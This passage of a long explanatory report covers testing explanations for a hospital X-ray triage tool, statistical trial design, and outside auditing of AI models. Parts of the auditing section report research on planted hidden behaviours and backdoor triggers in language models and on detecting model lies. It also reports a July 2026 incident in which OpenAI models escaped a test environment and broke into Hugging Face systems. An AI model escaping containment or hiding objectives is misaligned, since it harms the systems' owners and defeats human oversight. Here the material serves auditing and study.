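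The tester also has to score the films the tool gets right separately from those it gets wrong, because a good explanation should lead the radiologist to follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The invented figures below show the number of correct readings of 120 films.

| Condition | Tool right (90 films) | Tool wrong (30 films) | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 21 | 90 (75%) |
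| With the flag | 81 | 18 | 99 (83%) |
| With the flag and explanation A | 87 | 14 | 101 (84%) |
| With the flag and explanation B | 81 | 20 | 101 (84%) |

Explanations A and B each add two correct readings, but A makes radiologists agree with the tool more often whether or not it is right, while B helps them catch its errors. A increases overreliance, which means following wrong advice, from 12 films to 16. Radiologists working alone (first row) misread nine of the 30 films, so the flag accounts for only three of the 12 errors they make with it.

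Explanation A can be the better choice when the tool is more accurate. If the tool were wrong on 5% of films instead of 25%, radiologists would read about 94% of films correctly with A and 89% with B. But a hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the tool's mistakes needs B.

A study that shows participants only correct advice would favour A. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed only correct advice to keep the experiment short, and acknowledges this as a limitation. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers. Thirteen analysed correct and wrong advice separately, and only two used agreement with wrong advice as a separate measure.

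### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking users whether they trust a tool is easier than counting their errors. But trust is an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on a tool, as Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. More trust is also an improvement only when it is warranted. In some of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust. A hospital should want that result, but it would count as a failure on a trust questionnaire.

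In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a box around the finding combined with a written report highest. Yet across all explanation types, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

Reported distrust can be just as misleading. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but still relied on it. A review of trust studies, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. A supplier could truthfully quote that result, but it doesn't show whether radiologists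 catch more errors.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of heat maps with clinicians. The researchers gave 457 US clinicians short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases alone, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

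| Help given | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps led to an estimated improvement of 2.3 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They clearly did not undo the harm, but a modest benefit is still possible.

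One of the biased models had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice which area it highlights, know that this is the wrong place for pneumonia, and conclude that the model's answer is unreliable.

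### What newer trials found

On average, adding an explanation to an AI system's output improves people's performance only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reports a meta-analysis of 33 studies. With AI output and an explanation, people performed 0.52 standard deviations better than with no help, but only 0.09 better than with the output alone. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is 0.9 points. The gain over output alone was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but in those with the lowest risk it was 0.05 and could have been due to chance. Haag pooled overall accuracy, so these averages could include both explanations like A and explanations like B.

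Results for clinicians are similarly mixed. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

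Written explanations from language models look more promising at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases. One group worked alone. Of the other three, one saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with only a diagnosis.

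Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise wrong advice. Their breakdown supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. The table shows how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's diagnosis or the first item in its list.

| What the radiologist saw | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
|---|---|---|
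| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses from GPT-4 about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. A regression that adjusted for this difference still favoured the reasoning. There was no significant benefit in the cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, although leaving out the other cases also made a benefit harder to detect.

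In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first diagnosed rare blood diseases on their own, then saw a language model's answer, and finally saw its reasoning. When the model's response was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates were extremely imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

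The clearest success comes from a factory experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Siemens workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. All saw an AI quality score, and some also saw a heat map of suspected defects, which improved performance by 7.7 points. In a second experiment, radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays improved by 4.7 points with heat maps.

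Neither experiment included a group working without AI, so neither can show how much the whole system helped. The figures for the factory AI imply that it was wrong on only about five of the 200 boards, so much of the gain must have come from workers following correct scores more often. That is valuable in a factory, but it is weak evidence that heat maps reduce overreliance.

### Similar training cases

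Hardly anyone has tested whether comparing a new film with old ones helps radiologists, though they may find it natural. The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) covers medical imaging models that compare parts of a new image with learned examples. It found only two studies that tested the explanations on people, and only one of these, by Nicolson and colleagues, involved clinicians.

Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and similar parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the examples were added. The second drop could easily be due to chance, and it might also reflect practice, since everyone saw the examples last. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians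 would have done better by always accepting its estimate.

Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician relied on the model's estimate and it was better than their own, or ignored it and it was worse. The share of appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with the examples, which was also not significant. The examples slightly raised the clinicians' confidence but not their trust in the model.

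The effect of the examples varied widely between people. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with the examples, while another's fell from 97% to 69%, and some participants became less accurate. Participants who later said the examples had helped them tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve. The study had only ten participants, so its results only tentatively suggest that users should be able to switch such examples off.

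Haag's estimate for example-based explanations was no more encouraging, at 0.07 standard deviations with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. In an X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, radiologists did better with explanations that marked features of the film than with prototypes. The triage company should therefore reserve its five similar training films for auditors until a trial shows that they help radiologists.

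### Why some explanations help

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives the most convincing account of when explanations help, proposing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance when the maze was easy, but reduced it when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking comparatively easy. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

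People can check an answer only if they have something to check it against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions that most people can't answer, and gave them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased agreement with right answers but reduced it with wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

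For example, in an earlier stage of the same research, ChatGPT had to calculate how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square, but it assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then opened the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

This account also fits the heat-map results. A factory worker can check a highlighted patch for a missing component, but a clinician who sees highlighted bones learns that something may be wrong with the model, not whether the patient has pneumonia. For the X-ray tool, a heat map on a flagged film might lead the radiologist to a supposed lung edge that turns out to be a skin fold. When the tool wrongly leaves a film unflagged, the heat map may have nothing to highlight. Heat maps are therefore more likely to help with false alarms than with misses like film 4471.

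Explanations can also persuade people who don't check anything. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants followed its advice more when they could see that the sources agreed, but seeing a conflict didn't change their behaviour. Written explanations improved accuracy, but also made participants follow the advice more whether or not it was right. A supplier whose system combines X-rays with patient notes should expect users to follow its advice more when they are told that both sources agree.

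Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. It is unclear whether experts also make better use of explanations. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped experts but not others when the AI was uncertain. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites another in which less experienced clinicians gained the most.

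There is less evidence about time pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, found three studies that linked overreliance or similar biases to reassuring explanations or time pressure. The Siemens workers had only ten seconds per board and still benefited from heat maps, perhaps because the maps shortened the search. But every worker had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have changed the effect. The hospital should test its radiologists at the speed of a night shift, because results from a quiet room may not carry over.

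### What patients and applicants could do with an explanation

A person affected by a decision has to judge whether they have grounds to object, which is a different task from the radiologist's. Research on patients has mostly addressed other questions. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) studied how patients feel about AI diagnosis and what affects whether they choose it. They collected 2,675 survey responses to invented cases that varied in details such as the severity of the disease. But a patient who is willing to use such a tool may still be unable to tell when it has failed them.

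A useful test would give people explanations of several decisions, including some with a mistake they could recognise. For example, a loan applicant might receive a refusal based on the wrong income. The tester would ask each person what role the software played, which facts mattered, and whether they would object and why. The explanation works if people object to more of the faulty decisions than they would without it, but not to more of the sound ones. An explanation that reduces objections to both equally has reassured people without helping them spot mistakes.

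This is a real danger, because explanations made wrong answers more convincing in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the participants were answering trivia questions, and people may read a refusal of their own loan more critically.

Testers can also check whether people draw the right conclusions from an explanation. If a bank has told a refused applicant that $14,000 in her account would have been enough, the tester can ask her whether she would get the loan in two years with $16,000, then run her new details through the model and compare its answer with hers. Explanation cards need this kind of test too.

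Knowing that a wider air gap would have raised the score would be of little use to the patient in the X-ray case, since they can't measure the gap. They could dispute details they know about, such as when they arrived, how breathless they were or whether the film was theirs, and ask why staff opened eleven later films first. An explanation for patients should therefore include the times and order of events, and the hospital should test it on people who have never worked in a hospital.

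### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose radiologists follow the tool's wrong advice 40% of the time, and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 30%. It wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and uses the usual 5% significance level. If every decision is independent, the number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

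Here $p_1$ is 0.40 and $p_2$ is 0.30. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The result is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so the hospital should plan for about 355. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,470.

These totals include only decisions on wrong advice. If the tool is wrong on a quarter of the test films, each group needs 1,420 readings to produce 355 such decisions. Many published trials are much smaller. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, 23 radiologists saw step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4 was wrong in four of their cases, which gives 92 decisions on wrong advice. A trial of that size could easily miss a ten-point change.

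Decisions by the same person are also not independent, since a careless reader will accept many wrong flags. If different radiologists work with and without explanations, and each makes *m* decisions on wrong advice, the hospital has to multiply the total by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. With 30 decisions each and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.45. The trial then needs about 870 decisions per group, or 29 radiologists instead of 12.

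The hospital can reduce this number by having every radiologist read the films under each condition, because any general carelessness then affects all the conditions alike. But explanations may help some people and harm others, as in Nicolson and colleagues' study, and only more participants can average out that difference. The illustrative contract requires 12 radiologists and 30 wrong-advice films, or 360 decisions per condition. That seems just enough, but by a rough calculation, the trial has only about a 50% chance of detecting an average fall of 10 points if the true benefit varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 24 radiologists, the chance is about 85%.

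### A trial for the X-ray tool

The hospital should therefore double the number of radiologists. It should also add readings without the tool, which the contract's test leaves out. The figures in this plan are invented.

| Part of the trial | Plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 24 radiologists who work night shifts, a third of them trainees | Include the people who will use the tool, at different levels of experience |
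| Conditions | Film alone; film with flag or no flag; the same with an explanation | Separate the effect of the explanation from that of the tool |
| Order | Four radiologists in each of the six possible orders, with at least four weeks between sessions | Keep practice and memory from favouring one condition |
| Films | 120, including 20 misses and 10 false alarms by the tool | Provide 720 wrong-advice decisions per condition |
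| Correct answers | CT scan, or agreement of three specialists who don't see the tool's output | Make sure that the "wrong" advice is wrong |
| Time | 30 seconds per film | Imitate a busy night and keep each session to one hour |

The wrong advice should come from real errors made by the version of the tool that the hospital will use, shown with the explanations the tool produced for them. Invented errors with hand-drawn heat maps would not show whether the tool's own explanations help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, an intensive-care experiment, is a good model for checking the cases first. Its researchers tested their safe and unsafe recommendations on other doctors, who agreed with the ratings 93% of the time.

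For each film, the radiologist decides whether it shows a pneumothorax and how urgent the case is. Nobody tells the radiologists how many errors to expect from the tool or whether their own answers were correct. Each session begins with ten extra films on which the tool is right, so that the radiologists don't start out suspicious of it. Even so, a tool that is wrong on a quarter of films may put them on guard, and overreliance could be higher in normal use.

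Before the trial, the hospital publishes its main measure, the share of wrong advice about pneumothorax that radiologists follow. The explanation passes if this share falls and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero. Agreement with correct advice must also not drop by more than three percentage points, even at the lower end of its confidence interval, because an explanation that made radiologists reject all advice would also reduce the share of wrong advice they follow. The hospital reports misses and false alarms separately, along with reading times and each radiologist's results. If the explanation reduces only false alarms, the hospital can show it only on flagged films.

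The hospital couldn't run this trial on live patients because it would take too long. With 500 pneumothorax films a year and a tool that misses 10% of them, collecting 710 misses for two groups would take about 14 years. Once the explanation has passed, the hospital can switch it on only on randomly chosen nights. The log already records what the radiologist saw and when she opened each film, so the hospital can check whether the explanation changes how long patients with a pneumothorax wait.

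## Auditing the evidence and investigating a failure

The triage company produces most of the logs, heat maps and training-data traces that describe its own tool, and it could lose a customer if this evidence looks bad. An outside auditor should therefore test the evidence before the hospital relies on it. How much the auditor can test depends on what the two companies allow them to see.

### What each kind of access can establish

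*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, and white-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, and allows retraining. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents and the company's own test results. It complements the other three, because an auditor who has read every training record still needs access to the model to find out how it behaves.

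| Access | What the X-ray auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Scores for films of the auditor's choosing | Error rates, differences between groups of patients, effects of editing a film |
| Grey-box | The encoder's 768 numbers as well | Whether the encoder separates hospitals, and whether a miss began in the encoder or the classifier |
| White-box | Both sets of weights | Whether heat maps match the model, and which internal features drive a score |
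| Outside-the-box | Labelled films, training settings, earlier test results, interviews with staff | Wrong labels, overlap between training and test films, what the company knew and when |

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone cannot support a rigorous audit. A limited number of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove, without further assumptions, that there are none. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't study the parts of a product separately. If the tool misses cases on films from one machine, the fault could be in the encoder, the classifier or the software that prepares the image, and each needs a different repair. A developer that knows which films the auditor will use can also adjust the outputs for those films without fixing the flaw.

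Others defend testing models from the outside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and measures how the system would actually behave. mathbabe, who audits algorithms this way professionally, complains in the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that academics are writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. The hospital can answer its most basic question, how often the tool is wrong on the hospital's own films, from outputs alone.

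Companies resist deeper access because they fear leaks of trade secrets and personal data. Casper and colleagues reply that the auditor can run tests on the company's servers, so the weights never leave them. The auditor could also write the tests using a mock model and mock data, for the company to run on the real ones. This would suit X-rays, because the auditor would never need to see a patient's film. Some results, such as weights multiplied by internal activity, might still allow someone to reconstruct the weights, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes over particular requests.

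Auditors can also work at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving each person only the access their task requires. Those checking policies would read documents on ordinary company systems, and those testing models would work in a clean room with no outside network and no way to export data.

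These arrangements cost money, but access to code and staff can make an audit cheaper. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months finding the right fine-tuning settings, and an auditor who receives those settings doesn't have to repeat that work.

### What deeper access added in experiments

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access to a model helps an audit. They trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

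In estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was fairly large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

The result was very different when a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to another input. In the X-ray case, the company would return the score of a similar film for which the tool gave the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the auditing network separated swapped answers from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the network stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Raw scores and internal activity raised the average to roughly 0.7.

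Networks needed far less data to learn to detect a language model's lies when they were also given one layer of the model's internal activity. A network trained on 100 transcripts with that layer scored 0.92, slightly more than one trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. But networks that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, so an auditor can't assume that an excellent detector for one fault will find others.

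Access to training data has also helped. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

Other experiments found less benefit from internal tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and asked an AI agent to find them. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. That tool needed no internal access, and no internal tool did as well. The agent sometimes underused its tools or failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger investigator might get more from the same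 tools.

*Pando* (2026) offers a partial explanation for these mixed results. Querying a model worked at least as well as any internal method when the model's explanations were faithful, but some internal methods, particularly gradient-based ones, helped when explanations were missing or misleading. The triage tool gives no reasons for its scores, so internal access may be more useful there than for a chatbot that explains its answers.

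*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a medical audit. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each copy always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 independent cases (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). A simple script written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24.

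GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, and 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. An auditor can use a language model to suggest problems, but should check each one with a program before a person spends time on it. The stroke models had only 25 named inputs, such as age and blood pressure, while an X-ray has no such list for a language model to work through.

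These planted faults make it possible to score an audit, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's benefit on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### An audit of the X-ray tool

A provider that tries several methods can report only the one with the most favourable result, so the auditor should fix the methods, settings, samples and pass marks in writing before anyone sees a result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that auditors should be free to define the criteria themselves, not just validate the company's. Liu and Yang set a good example by committing their judging rules before the first run and listing every later change, but they kept the plan in a private repository. The auditor of the X-ray tool should give the hospital a dated copy of the audit plan.

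The auditor first computes the fingerprints of the encoder and classifier on the live server and compares them with the lineage record and the log. The auditor then runs 300 films through both the live tool and the archived copy. If the scores differ by more than the agreed tolerance, the company is running a different product from the one it documented. Comparing scores also exposes swapped answers, which an auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs could not detect. Finally, the auditor opens 50 labelled films to check that the images, labels and source hospitals match the record.

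If the encoder company keeps the 800,000 pretraining films private, they are harder to check. Membership tests may give some evidence of whether a particular film was used, but *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger signals for data used late in training than for pretraining data. If encoders behave similarly, these tests will be weakest on the pretraining films, which the hospital knows least about.

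Next, the auditor (not the company) picks 50 films at random from the log and recomputes their heat maps with the documented baseline and settings. A match shows that the company stored what its software produced, but the maps could still be unfaithful, so the auditor also covers the highest-ranked areas and checks whether the scores fall as predicted.

Third, the auditor runs the shortcut tests on films the company has never used, repeating the chest-drain comparison and trying to guess the source hospital from the 768 numbers. A clean result means little unless the test could have found a problem, so a colleague should first prepare ten copies of the classifier and secretly retrain five of them to rely on a shortcut. If the auditor can't identify the five, the test is too weak. The audit report should state the smallest planted flaw the auditor could find, because the only flaw GPT-6 Astra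 missed was the smallest reversal. The colleague should plant several kinds of flaw, because in *How to train your model organism* (2026) an AI auditor's success at finding bias planted in clinical models depended strongly on the type of bias, with racial bias found most often and age bias least often.

The auditor then traces several disputed scores with a second attribution method from a different family, since different families often disagree. This check is useful only if the second method is accurate. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods by planting harmful examples in the data used to fine-tune language models and counting how many of each method's ten highest-ranked examples were planted. The table shows the results for one model, Llama-2.

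| Method | Harmful examples | Examples with a hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| LESS, based on gradients | 90.4% | 12.1% |
| RepT, the method the paper introduces | 99.6% | 100% |

Someone who tested LESS only on the harmful examples would have thought it excellent. The standard influence function should do much better on the triage company's small classifier than on a language model, but the auditor can check this with little effort. The test is to give 30 training films the wrong label in a copy of the data, retrain, and count how many of them each method finds. If two methods pass but attribute a real score to different films, the auditor should retrain without each method's top 20 films in turn and use the change in the score to decide between the methods.

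The auditor checks the user study last, recalculating the main result from the individual readings and confirming that the hospital wrote its plan before the first session, used the current version of the tool and reported every radiologist who took part. Leaving two of the 24 radiologists out of the results might make a failed trial look successful.

Buscemi and colleagues sort such checks by whether they concern the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. An auditor who works only from files could easily neglect processes. By spending a night in the reading room, the auditor could see whether staff open unflagged films in order of arrival. The audit should also include expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend withdrawing a finding automatically once a key assumption no longer holds, and a new encoder fingerprint would be a clear trigger.

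### How many cases to check

Suppose the auditor draws 299 log entries at random, replays them and finds no mismatch. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* cases without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 299, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. A higher failure rate would make that chance smaller. The auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of entries fail. With 298 entries, the chance would be just over 5%.

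One mismatch among 299 entries raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. To stay below 1%, the auditor would need 473 entries with no more than one mismatch. The auditor must fix the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps drawing entries until the result looks good will eventually get a good result.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 299 films come from only 100 patients, they provide less evidence than 299 independent films would, just as Liu and Yang's 72 runs counted as 24.

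A random sample of all films can badly mislead an auditor about missed diagnoses. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 100,000 films a year show a pneumothorax. A broken tool that never flagged anything would miss every one of them, yet it would be wrong on only 0.5% of films, which is below the 1% limit. It would also have a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 random films. To measure misses, the auditor has to sample films with a confirmed pneumothorax, identified from final diagnoses rather than from the tool's flags.

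### Investigating a failure

The first step in an investigation is to preserve the evidence. For film 4471, the hospital stops automatic deletion and copies the film, the log and the software versions listed in the log. The investigator then runs the film through the archived software again. If the score is again 0.31, the failure is repeatable and the investigator can run experiments on it.

Before running any tests, the investigator lists the possible causes and the results expected from each. This helps avoid stopping at the first plausible cause. The tests and results below are invented.

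| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the film | Compare its fingerprint with the log | They match |
| Wrong training labels | Correct the six known errors and retrain | Score rises to 0.44 |
| Too few training films of patients lying down with a pneumothorax | Add 300 such films and retrain | Score rises to 0.58 |
| Portable machine, regardless of position | Score portable films of patients sitting up | No unusual drop |
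| Staff read films out of order | Reconstruct the night with films in arrival order | Film opened at 04:24, not 06:14 |

Each test changes one thing and needs a control. For instance, adding 300 films of standing patients leaves the score between 0.30 and 0.33, so more data alone does not explain the rise to 0.58.

The investigator should then combine the changes that helped. Correcting the labels or adding the films is not enough alone, but making both changes raises the score to 0.71, which is enough for a flag. Neither problem was therefore the sole cause of the missed flag. The investigator also has to rerun the whole test set, because a change that gets film 4471 flagged may cause false alarms on other films. Adding film 4471 to the training data would probably raise its score, but would not explain why the model missed it originally.

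The reading order is a separate cause of the delay. Reader 07 would probably have opened the film within minutes if it had been flagged. Reading in order of arrival would have saved an hour and 50 minutes even without a flag. These savings overlap, so the investigator should report what would have happened under each change rather than divide the four hours between them.

If the evidence points to the pretraining films but nobody can afford to retrain the encoder without them, the report should list them as a suspected cause.

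Anthropic traced the tendency of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in Russian to training data. Descriptions of the model's internal activity led researchers to suspect this cause, but the decisive evidence was the half-translated examples they then found in the data. The most direct test of whether such examples were responsible is to correct them, retrain the model and check whether the Russian replies stop.

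A more serious case shows how little an outside investigator may be allowed to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't replay the failure, which is the first thing an investigator of film 4471 would do.

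The incident also did not trigger California's reporting law for developers of the most advanced models. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only narrowly defined critical incidents, such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

### How far outside auditing has got

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only level one, and Brundage and colleagues judged levels three and four not yet feasible. They recommend that the most advanced developers aim for level two, at which auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole.

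On 3 December 2026, the White House announced deadlines for safety monitoring and outside audits that it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

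Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who sees only outputs. The value of the audits will depend on the access the contracts give auditors.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is even looser. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither set of promises would give the hospital's auditor the right to see the encoder company's weights or its 800,000 films.
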